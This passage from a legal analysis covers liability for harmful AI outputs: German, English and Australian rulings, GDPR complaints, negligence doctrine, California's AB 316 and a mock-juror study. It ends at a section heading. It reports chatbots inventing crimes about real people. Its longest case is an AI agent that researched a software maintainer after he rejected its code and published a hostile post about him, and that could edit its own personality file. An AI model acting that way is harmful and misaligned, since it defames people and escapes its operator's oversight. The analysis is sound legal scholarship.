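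This matters less than it might seem for orders to stop. German claimants normally send a warning letter before they sue, since otherwise they may have to pay the legal costs if the defendant gives in at once. The provider has therefore usually had notice by the time a judge sees the case.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's information until they know it is illegal. LG München I held that Google could not rely on this protection because it had done more than host. The court also noted that the Act does not stop courts from ordering a host to end a violation, so the protection would not necessarily have defeated the claim even if it had applied.

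The judges also worried that victims would have no remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never accused it of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious falsehoods, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some investigation to disprove.

### Readers, opinions and proof

Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. In *Walters*, a similar argument helped OpenAI win. LG München I compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. A publisher is liable for a front-page claim that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges also found no sign in the Overview that its content might be unreliable, and said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

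The claim that the shop was known for dubious practices was partly a value judgment, so the court treated it as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions quite generously. This one lost that protection mainly because it rested on a false factual claim, that the shop was linked to the other firms. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and no person held it as a conviction. The lack of a human author thus weakened Google's claim to free speech, although it helps American providers against claims of actual malice.

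Google also carried much of the burden of proof. When a factual claim damages a reputation, the defendant has to show that it is true. Complaints from unknown customers on review sites were not enough. The publisher had to disprove only the less damaging claims. It failed to disprove one, that it worked with a debt-collection company, so Google may keep making that claim. The court also refused to ban an accusation that appeared in neither Overview but that readers might have inferred.

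By the time of the hearing, the search produced a different text, which warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm. Google said this removed any danger of repetition. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The Munich court thus granted the order partly because a lasting correction is difficult to make, a difficulty that weakens the notice theory in America.

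### An interim order with an uncertain future

The judgment is an interim order by a court of first instance. In interim proceedings, the parties only have to make their facts credible, whereas a full trial would test the evidence more thoroughly. PPC Land reports that the German publishers' and booksellers' association supplied the sworn statement that the publisher had no connection to the other firms, and Google did not seriously contest it.

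In *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), a Google spokesperson called the errors "specific and narrow" and said the company planned to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich and end there, because German procedure does not allow interim cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice. A ruling for the whole country would have to come from full proceedings or another case.

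The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* predicts that Google will cite LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after that ruling. The owner of several perfume brands had objected to AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper "scent twins", and argued that Google profited by sending people to its own advertisers. The court rejected the claim and treated the Overviews as a search format that summarised other people's pages.

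The two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggest. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used the trademarks to promote its own goods, and Google does not sell perfume. The AI-generated texts in the Berlin case also largely matched the search results below them and included a link for each statement. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own would encourage companies to remove too much content.

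Grünecker's objection is strongest when an Overview accurately summarises a lie on somebody's website. The Munich court's best reason for liability, that no source contained the claim, would not apply in that case. Its remarks about Google's own wording would still support liability, but the Berlin reasoning weighs against it. The objection is weaker for invented accusations, because removing a claim that has no source takes very little true information off the internet.

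Other German courts have moved toward the Munich court's position under different laws. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a commentary on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Vetrugno also cites a May 2026 decision by the higher regional court in Hamm, which allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees the rulings as converging and expects the Hamm appeal to reopen the question. But the Hamm case concerns unfair competition, so even a clear ruling on appeal might not settle the rule for personality rights.

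The Munich judges refused to limit their order to Germany, and other EU countries generally have to recognise it. In the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won in America anyway. The Act is of little help to Google because the company does so much business in Europe.

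### Earlier orders in Kiel and Hamburg

The regional court in Kiel had ruled on a case involving simpler software in February 2024. A business-information website automatically collected official notices and attached them to company profiles. It wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the commercial register because it had no assets. The court held that the website's operator was a direct interferer. It reasoned that the operator had chosen to let software publish on its site, so it could not avoid liability by saying that no person had been involved.

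The software in the Kiel case sorted records and did not compose answers, but the court rejected the excuse that the machine did it, which is also the most obvious excuse for a chatbot's operator.

A Hamburg court applied the same idea to a chatbot in September 2025. Grok's account on X had given a user a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. LG Hamburg (2025) banned the statement and held that AI authorship made no difference, because xAI operated the account and had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them there.

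The judges did not think users would discount the claim just because it came from a chatbot. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so people were likely to give them extra weight. A provider that advertises its chatbot as reliable will therefore find it harder to argue later that nobody should have believed the chatbot.

The order is only a few paragraphs long, and nobody argued the other side. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that xAI had to show that the claim was true and made no submission about it. Grok had also posted the claim publicly. A provider whose chatbot answers one user in private could argue that it has not presented the answer to the public in the same way, although the Munich reasoning about Google's own words would still apply.

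### When German law does require fault

The Munich publisher did not ask for damages. If it had, section 823 of the Civil Code would have required it to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently. Section 824, which covers false factual claims that endanger someone's credit or livelihood, also applies to a person who did not know that the claim was false but should have known.

Google's handling of the complaint would be good evidence of negligence for the period after 2 February. LG München I found that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources and did not, even after the publisher complained. For sales lost in January, the publisher would need something like Volokh's design theory, with that comparison as the precaution Google failed to take. The publisher would also have to link particular losses to the Overview.

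German courts award an individual money for the injury to her personality right itself only if the violation is serious and nothing else can remedy it, and they consider how blameworthy the defendant was. A private person who gets one false answer stopped would probably recover only her legal costs.

Fault also matters if the provider breaks the order. The fine is partly a punishment, so German constitutional law requires at least negligence. Suppose the lawyer gets an injunction, the provider installs the best filter available, and the chatbot later repeats the accusation in words that the filter misses. The provider still has to stop the new version, but a court might not fine it, which is sensible because nobody can control the software perfectly.

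### English libel law

English law goes further than German law by allowing damages without fault. In the leading case, *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper sketch described Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham, enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up, but a real barrister had the same name, and his friends testified that they thought the article was about him. The jury awarded the barrister £1,750, a large sum at the time, and the House of Lords upheld the award. It held that a libel depends on what readers reasonably understand, not on what the writer meant.

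A chatbot that invents a crime and attaches it to a real name does much the same thing as that newspaper. English defamation law also covers confusion between two real people. In *Newstead v. London Express* (1940), a newspaper correctly reported that a Harold Newstead from Camberwell was guilty of bigamy, and another Harold Newstead from the same area sued. He won in principle, but the jury awarded him a farthing in damages.

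The Defamation Act 2013 has since made such claims harder. A statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019) that courts must look at the statement's actual effect, including how many people read it and who they were. A claim over a false answer seen by one sceptical journalist, as in *Walters*, would almost certainly fail, but a contractor that lost several large orders because of a false answer could meet the test.

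The other limit protects secondary publishers, traditionally newsagents and libraries among others. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement has a defence if it took reasonable care and had no reason to believe it was contributing to a libel. A company can claim this status if it only provides the system that makes a statement available electronically.

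An AI provider would try to fit that description, but the defence assumes that someone else wrote the words. The Act defines the author as the originator of the statement. When the accusation appears in no source, the provider seems the best candidate, because the user only asked a question and the model is not a legal person. Even if a court accepted the defence, it would be of little use after the provider received a clear complaint.

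*Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009) gives a provider a better argument. The High Court held that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results, because it had produced them automatically without any human input. Read literally, that reasoning would also cover a chatbot's answer. But the extracts contained words that other people had written on other sites, and the judge saw Google as a facilitator. A court that followed the Munich reasoning would distinguish the case on that ground.

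If the provider is a publisher, several of the usual English defences fit poorly, because nobody at the company believed anything about the lawyer. The public-interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. The honest-opinion defence requires an opinion that somebody could honestly hold and, normally, that the defendant did hold. The provider could still prove that the accusation was true, or make a formal offer of amends with a correction, an apology and compensation. An offer of amends suits an honest mistake well, because a claimant who refuses it generally loses unless she can show that the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to her and was false.

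Claimants may also have trouble suing an American provider in England. If the defendant is based abroad, the 2013 Act requires that England be clearly the most appropriate place to sue. A London solicitor with local clients could probably meet this test, but an international celebrity might not.

### Publication in Australia

In *Fairfax Media v. Voller* (2021), Australia's highest court rejected the argument that a publisher must intend to communicate the harmful words. Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, had sued several news companies over comments that the public left on their Facebook pages. The court held that the companies were publishers of the comments because they had voluntarily participated by setting up the pages and inviting discussion, even if they did not know what people would write.

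The rule should apply even more readily to a provider whose own system writes the words. But in *Google v. Defteros* (2022) the same court held that Google did not publish a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. Distributors can also rely on the defence of innocent dissemination, but it excludes the author or originator of the words, so a chatbot provider would face the same difficulty as in England. Since 2021, most Australian states have also required claimants to show serious harm.

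Brian Hood, the mayor of a town near Melbourne, came close to testing these rules. ChatGPT had said he went to prison in a bribery scandal, when he had actually been the whistleblower. He threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but dropped the matter the following year, after the answer had changed.

### The data protection route

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals another way to challenge false information about themselves. LG München I held that the publisher could not rely on it because it does not protect companies. A company that handles information about a person must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The person can demand a correction or complain to a regulator without having to show that anyone intended the error.

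Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

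Holmen typed the question himself, so he would have trouble proving publication in a defamation claim. The GDPR does not require publication, so it can help people who find a false accusation before anyone else does.

OpenAI could argue that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing and that a language model's purpose is to produce likely text, not to keep records about people. A task force of European data protection authorities considered this point in a 2024 report. It accepted that the systems work with probabilities but observed that users will probably take the answers as accurate. It concluded that warning users about errors is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. Although the report does not bind courts, it suggests that regulators will give disclaimers little weight.

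It is less clear what a correction would involve. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could block certain outputs but not correct the information inside the model. After Holmen's complaint, noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT now searched the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer, but argued that the false data might still be in the model. A regulator would have to decide whether the GDPR is satisfied once users stop seeing the accusation, or whether the company must also change the model, even though nobody can locate the error in it.

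The GDPR also allows compensation, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice has held that compensation depends on fault, but the company must prove it was not responsible, so the victim does not have to explain how the model works. Regulators can impose fines only for intentional or negligent violations. In *Russmedia* (2025), a case about a fake sexual advertisement, the Court held that an online marketplace could not use the EU's hosting shield to avoid its data protection duties. The shield is therefore unlikely to protect a provider whose own system produced the false information.

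Holmen's complaint does not appear to have led to a published decision.

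## Negligence, and whose act an output is

A victim who cannot prove that anyone intended or knew about a harmful output may still have a claim in negligence, the general civil claim for harm caused by carelessness. American libel law uses this standard for most private claimants, but negligence also covers many other kinds of harm, from bad medical advice to deleted files. Because the words or picture came from software, a court must decide whose conduct to examine before it can decide who was careless.

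### Why the victim cannot sue the system

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors, explains that an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay compensation under American tort law. A judgment against an AI system would be worthless anyway, because it owns nothing.

A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as it did with corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that gives a good reason to doubt this would help. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that several American states already let an AI system run a limited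 liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue such a company, but if its founder had put no money into it, the victim would still need to hold the founder liable to collect damages.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence on the job even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law does not extend this rule to computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them. Calling a product an "AI agent" therefore has no legal effect by itself.

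Suppose a shop carefully chooses and tests a chatbot, which then falsely tells one customer that another is a thief. If the law treated the chatbot as an employee, the shop would be liable whenever a careful human assistant would not have made that mistake, whereas if the chatbot is an instrument, the victim must show that the shop itself was careless. Gervais and Nay want courts to attribute AI conduct to human principals through agency law and related doctrines. Contract law already does something similar, since American statutes bind a business to deals its software makes even if no person reviewed them. But a contract depends on what the other side could reasonably rely on, so a business can be bound by one without anyone having been careless.

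### Moffatt and the chatbot that answered for itself

The best-known ruling on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the website's own page on the policy, under which passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied, and got no refund.

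Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is his description of what the argument implied, though news reports later attributed it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for both.

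Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Rivers based the duty on the relationship between a business and its customer, so the decision is much less useful to someone without that relationship. He found Air Canada careless on hardly any evidence about the chatbot, because the airline provided none, and he did not say how much testing would have been enough. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the airline could have compared the chatbot's answer with its own web page.

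### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has turned the same principle into a statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars any civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including providers, deployers and users, from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument, which the law bars. Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records amendments of 2 September that clarified which defences remain. As enacted, the law lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the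 fault of others.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the law "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate than the "simple but powerful guardrail" described in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). A claimant still has to prove every element of her case, and one of the bill's supporters told the Senate that it would not make this easier.

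A provider cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but the exception for foreseeability lets it argue that no careful company could have predicted what the model did. A jury may confuse the two arguments, because both rest on evidence that the model is hard to predict. A judge could admit that evidence to show what the company should have expected, and tell the jury not to treat the model as the wrongdoer.

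### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They worry that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by replacing people with software that has none. They would have courts judge AI by objective standards, which in practice means judging the people who design, maintain and use it.

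Ayres and Balkin describe three ways people should answer for AI systems. A company that uses AI in place of an employee should owe the same care as if the employee were still doing the work. A company that trains or supervises a system badly should be liable much as it would be for a badly designed product. A company that hosts a system for others should make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would ask only whether the people behind the AI acted reasonably.

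One proposal for AI-generated false accusations compares the provider to the maker of a defective product rather than to a careless journalist. Designers would have to choose training material with care, build filters, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. A warning would not excuse a bad design. Users would also have duties, including taking reasonable steps to check an accusation before spreading it.

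Ayres and Balkin's main justification is that intent requirements, such as the one for threats in *Counterman*, protect human freedom, whereas a program has no freedom to lose and no fear of being sued. This is true of the program but not of its provider, which may suppress true information to avoid liability. They reply that the law does not excuse malicious defamation just because listeners might want to hear it. That reply does not address the concern about honest mistakes that underlies the actual malice rule.

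American courts could not adopt the whole proposal, because the actual malice rule binds them. Replacing purpose with reasonableness in criminal law would also send people to prison for carelessness. The proposal is much more persuasive for civil claims that do not involve protected speech, although there it mostly restates negligence law.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An episode from February 2026 is a good test of these ideas. An account run by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice.

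Shambaugh investigated on his blog, The Shamblog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that the agent's post went up eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active at regular intervals, day and night. In mid-February the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator was a deployer because they ran the agent, using OpenClaw, a free tool for building such agents, and models from several companies. A follow-up on the blog reprints the operator's statement and the agent's personality file.

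By this account, the operator told the agent to:

- find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes;
- check for replies on a schedule and manage that schedule itself;
- set up a website and blog frequently about its work;
- deal with comments on its code alone ("you respond, dont ask me").

The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back and not "stand down". It also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole".

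The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reactions. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, it is still unclear why the operator let the agent run for another six days.

Nobody has verified any of this, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* questioned the early coverage because an older template on the agent's site suggested that somebody had instructed it to blog. The operator has since confirmed that instruction, but telling an agent to blog is very different from ordering an attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per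 cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He points to the speed of the research and the contrast between the agent's polished prose and the operator's misspelt statement.

It is also unclear who wrote the most aggressive lines in the personality file. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. But the file included an instruction for the agent to notify the operator of any change. The operator therefore wrote the line, missed the notice or never received one.

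Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy hardly matters. He is right about attribution, because the operator set up the agent, its blog and its accounts in every version of events except the one with no agent. But autonomy does matter for fault, because an operator who approved the post published it deliberately, whereas one who never saw it can only have been careless.

### Duty to a stranger

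To win a negligence case under American law, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

A person can owe a duty of care to a stranger without a contract, as drivers do to every pedestrian. The usual American rule is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, but the duty covers only people whom the conduct foreseeably endangers. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a parcel that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which hit a woman standing well away from him. She lost because nobody could have foreseen that pushing the man would endanger her.

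Someone a chatbot falsely accuses is in a better position than she was. A provider that lets users ask about real people knows that some wrong answers will be about real people, even if it cannot predict which people. The operator of MJ Rathbun had even more warning, because the agent's job was to send unrequested code to volunteers, who were bound to reject some of it. A court could easily find the risk to those volunteers foreseeable, but it is much less certain that the court would recognise a duty to protect them from non-physical harm.

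### Breach and the price of a filter

Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke loose and sank. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

Suppose a chatbot's false accusations can be expected to cause $10 million of harm next year, in 1,000 incidents that cost the victims $10,000 each. A filter that costs $4 million a year would cut the expected harm to $3 million. The provider is negligent if it does not install the filter, because it could prevent $7 million of harm for $4 million.

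The result changes easily with the assumptions:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm it prevents | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | $4 million | $7 million | Yes |
| The same filter, if it also blocks true answers worth $3.5 million to users | $7.5 million | $7 million | No |
| The same filter at a provider that causes only $5 million of harm | $4 million | $3.5 million | No |
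| A second filter on top of the first | $2.5 million | $2 million | No |

The second row shows why providers will stress the true information that a filter removes. The third shows why a popular service may have to install a filter that a small rival can reasonably do without: the harm grows with every answer, while the filter's cost depends only partly on the number of users.

On these figures, a provider that has installed the first filter has taken reasonable care, so about 300 victims bear the remaining $3 million of harm themselves. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay them.

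Real cases are rarely this neat, because nobody can reliably price a ruined reputation and juries usually hear about reasonable care rather than a formula. The sums still help identify the evidence a claimant needs, most of which the provider holds: what the precaution would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented, and what users would have lost.

The calculation is easy for MJ Rathbun's operator, because reading a blog post about a named person before it goes online takes only a few minutes. By their own account, the operator had also told the agent not to ask before responding. Giving up such an obvious chance to catch the problem is strong evidence of carelessness.

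### What counts as proof of care

Defendants often point to what others in their industry do, which is good evidence but does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. A claimant could use the same argument against a provider that, like OpenAI in the *Walters* case, presents its efforts as the best in the industry. But she would need evidence of a better method.

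Test results can help either side. A provider that measures how often its system invents crimes, and fixes the worst failures before release, has a good answer to a claim of carelessness. If it finds the same failures and releases the system unchanged, its own report is strong evidence for the claimant. Not testing at all would be a poor strategy in a negligence case, because the jury can hold the company to what reasonable testing would have revealed.

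How a company responds to reports also matters. Air Canada admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it had noted the problem to update the chatbot. A quick correction reduces later harm and shows care from then on. American federal courts generally do not allow later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, so providers have less reason to fear that fixing a fault will be treated as a confession. MJ Rathbun's operator did much less, giving it one vague instruction and letting it run for six more days. That would be persuasive evidence of carelessness for any harm during those days, but it cannot show that the operator was careless before the attack appeared.

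Moffatt and Walters both had little evidence about the software, but Moffatt won and Walters lost. Rivers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that contradicted the airline's website, while the Georgia judge expected Walters to show what a reasonable company would have done differently. Most American courts would probably require the same of a claimant. A claimant who cannot afford an expert is therefore at a serious disadvantage, unless the mistake is as easy to check as Air Canada's.

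### Can an unpredictable output be foreseeable?

Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a provider rarely has a defence just because nobody could have predicted the exact sentence its model produced. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his burns because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable.

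In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that invented output is partly calculable. They study a very simple mathematical model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it chooses the next. In their example of a legal brief, the model repeats the facts, produces six pieces of sound legal reasoning, and then invents a precedent. The unusual legal question in the prompt gradually pulls the model over a threshold that they can compute.

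Restrepo and colleagues stress that their model is a deliberate simplification, so a provider cannot use it to calculate when a commercial chatbot will fail. For a claimant, it is enough that models are known to invent facts about people, which Kalai and colleagues' statistical work already makes clear. The more useful lesson from the legal brief is that a run of correct answers may come just before a false one, so a user who checks only the beginning can be badly misled. A provider that relies on users to catch mistakes should take this into account.

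Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. An agent that researches a volunteer and publishes an attack on his character because he declined its code sounds bizarre, and Shambaugh himself called it the first case of its kind. A false and hostile post about somebody who turned the agent down is much easier to foresee, given that the operator had it blog constantly, handle rejections alone and push back. The broader description is fairer because it covers the risk that a human check would have addressed. The operator's best reply is that hobbyists in February 2026 had little reason to expect an agent to research a critic. Later operators can hardly argue this after the publicity.

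The operator's defence is not much stronger if the agent edited its own personality file. The operator may not have foreseen that the agent would add the line "Don't stand down", but it was foreseeable that a file which shapes the agent's behaviour might change for the worse if nobody checked it.

### Causation and the user's own wrongdoing

The claimant has to show that she would probably have escaped the harm if the defendant had taken care. The filter in the example stops 700 of 1,000 incidents, so each victim can argue that it had a 70 per cent chance of protecting her. A cheaper filter that costs $1 million and stops 400 incidents would also be well worth installing. But each victim's chance would then be only 40 per cent, so all of them would lose on the statistics alone, even though the provider was clearly careless. A victim can avoid relying on the statistics by testing the filter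 on the actual prompt, but only if the provider kept its logs and the court makes it hand them over.

Shambaugh would have less trouble with a claim against the operator, since the post would presumably not have appeared if the operator had read and rejected it. A claim against the company whose model wrote the post would be harder. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh would first have to find out which model wrote the post, and its provider could then argue that it had seen only part of the agent's activity.

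A user's misconduct complicates causation further. Suppose a man uses an image editor with no safeguards to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image. The provider will argue that he caused the harm. American courts generally ask whether the risk of such an act was part of what made the provider's conduct careless. A caretaker who leaves a building unlocked can be liable for a burglary, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. By the same reasoning, the provider should remain liable if the purpose of the missing safeguard is to stop users like him. Ayres and Balkin likewise would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse.

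The provider has a better argument when a user spends hours defeating a good filter, or downloads a model and retrains it to remove the safeguards. The provider can argue that it took reasonable care and that the user deliberately undid its precautions. Even then, if the trick was well known and easy to block, a jury could find that the provider should have blocked it.

A user's ordinary carelessness seldom ends the provider's responsibility. After the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to him that AI had invented. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. If Shambaugh sued over those quotations, a court could find both the publisher and the AI provider at fault and let a jury divide the blame.

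### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors might handle that task. Their November 2026 experiment used 199 Americans from the online research panel Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, for a total of 398 sets of answers. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

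Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system. After being told that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided the fault again without it. In a third round, they learned how their percentages would affect the money.

Of the 190 participants whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 69, or 36 per cent, blamed the AI system in at least one case. Participants blamed it in 97 of the 389 usable sets of answers. When they could no longer blame the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the company, in 71 of those 97 sets, or 73 per cent.

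Three participants started from the same division in the manuscript case: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The table shows how they reassigned the AI system's 15 per cent, and how a loss of $100,000 would then be divided if the victim's own fault reduces the award and each defendant pays only its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives if both pay | Victim receives if the user has no money |
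|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second roughly kept the original proportions among the other three. The third shifted blame towards the victim and the user, and lowered the company's share.

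The 73 per cent figure counts both the second and the third participant because it assumes that the company should absorb everything. A juror who regards the AI as an instrument need not accept that, since an instrument has no fault to pass on. The stricter measure, which counts only people like the third participant, shows a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 sets (27 per cent). That substantial minority suggests that a rule like AB 316 may not be enough, because it stops a defendant from blaming the machine but some jurors will do so without prompting.

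Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent AI companies and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either. Companies might object that jurors would then invent fault to make the party with money pay. The third round offers some reassurance, because participants who learned about rules with a sharp cut-off moved across it in only 10 of 258 sets, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all the rules, the shift in the victim's favour was about 4 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. Joint liability would not help when jurors move the blame onto the victim, as they did in 40 of the 97 sets. In 23 of those 40, they did not add to the user's share.

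These participants worked alone, with no lawyers, witnesses or discussion, so real juries may behave differently. The invented victims had also contributed to their own losses, for example by ignoring advice to back up their data. Someone whom a chatbot accuses without any basis has done nothing comparable. A woman whose public photographs were turned into nude images may be more likely to be blamed, because one of the invented cases involved a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos.

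### Harm that negligence law does not cover

Even a claimant who proves carelessness and causation may lose because of the kind of harm she suffered. Negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, so it would cover kidney damage caused by a chatbot's diet plan. False accusations and fake nudes mostly cause lost income, humiliation and fear, which the law compensates less readily.

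Courts generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, because one careless act can cost many people money. Moffatt could recover because the rule has an exception for people who reasonably rely on a careless statement. A lawyer who loses clients because a chatbot falsely accused her falls outside that exception, since it was her clients who relied on the chatbot. Her proper claim is defamation, and courts tend to be wary of claimants who relabel a libel claim as negligence to escape the restrictions of libel law.

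The rules on emotional harm are also strict. Many American courts require the claimant to have been in physical danger or to have become physically ill, and English courts require a recognised psychiatric illness. But American courts have long made exceptions for activities that are especially likely to cause serious distress when done carelessly, such as delivering news of a death or handling a body. The councillor whom an image app depicted nude could argue that generating realistic pictures of real people is another such activity. The argument is reasonable because the distress is so predictable, but she would be asking the court to extend the law.

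The evidence that the operator was careless in Shambaugh's case is strong, but his main losses were the hours he spent on a public reply and the risk to his reputation. He wrote that the reply had worked "for now", although The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent. A negligence claim would probably fail for lack of compensable harm. A libel claim would suit his injury better, if he could identify the operator and point to false statements of fact among the insults.

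## Product liability: treating the system as a defective product

A victim who sues in negligence has to show that a company was careless, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under product liability, she has to show instead that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The manufacturer then has to pay, whatever its staff intended or knew and, at least in theory, however careful they were.

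American courts developed this rule for physical goods. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit William Greenman. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable so that manufacturers, rather than injured people who could not protect themselves, would bear the cost of such injuries. Courts later let bystanders sue too, as Florida's supreme court did in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976). Without that extension, many victims of AI output could not sue under this rule.

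### Three kinds of defect

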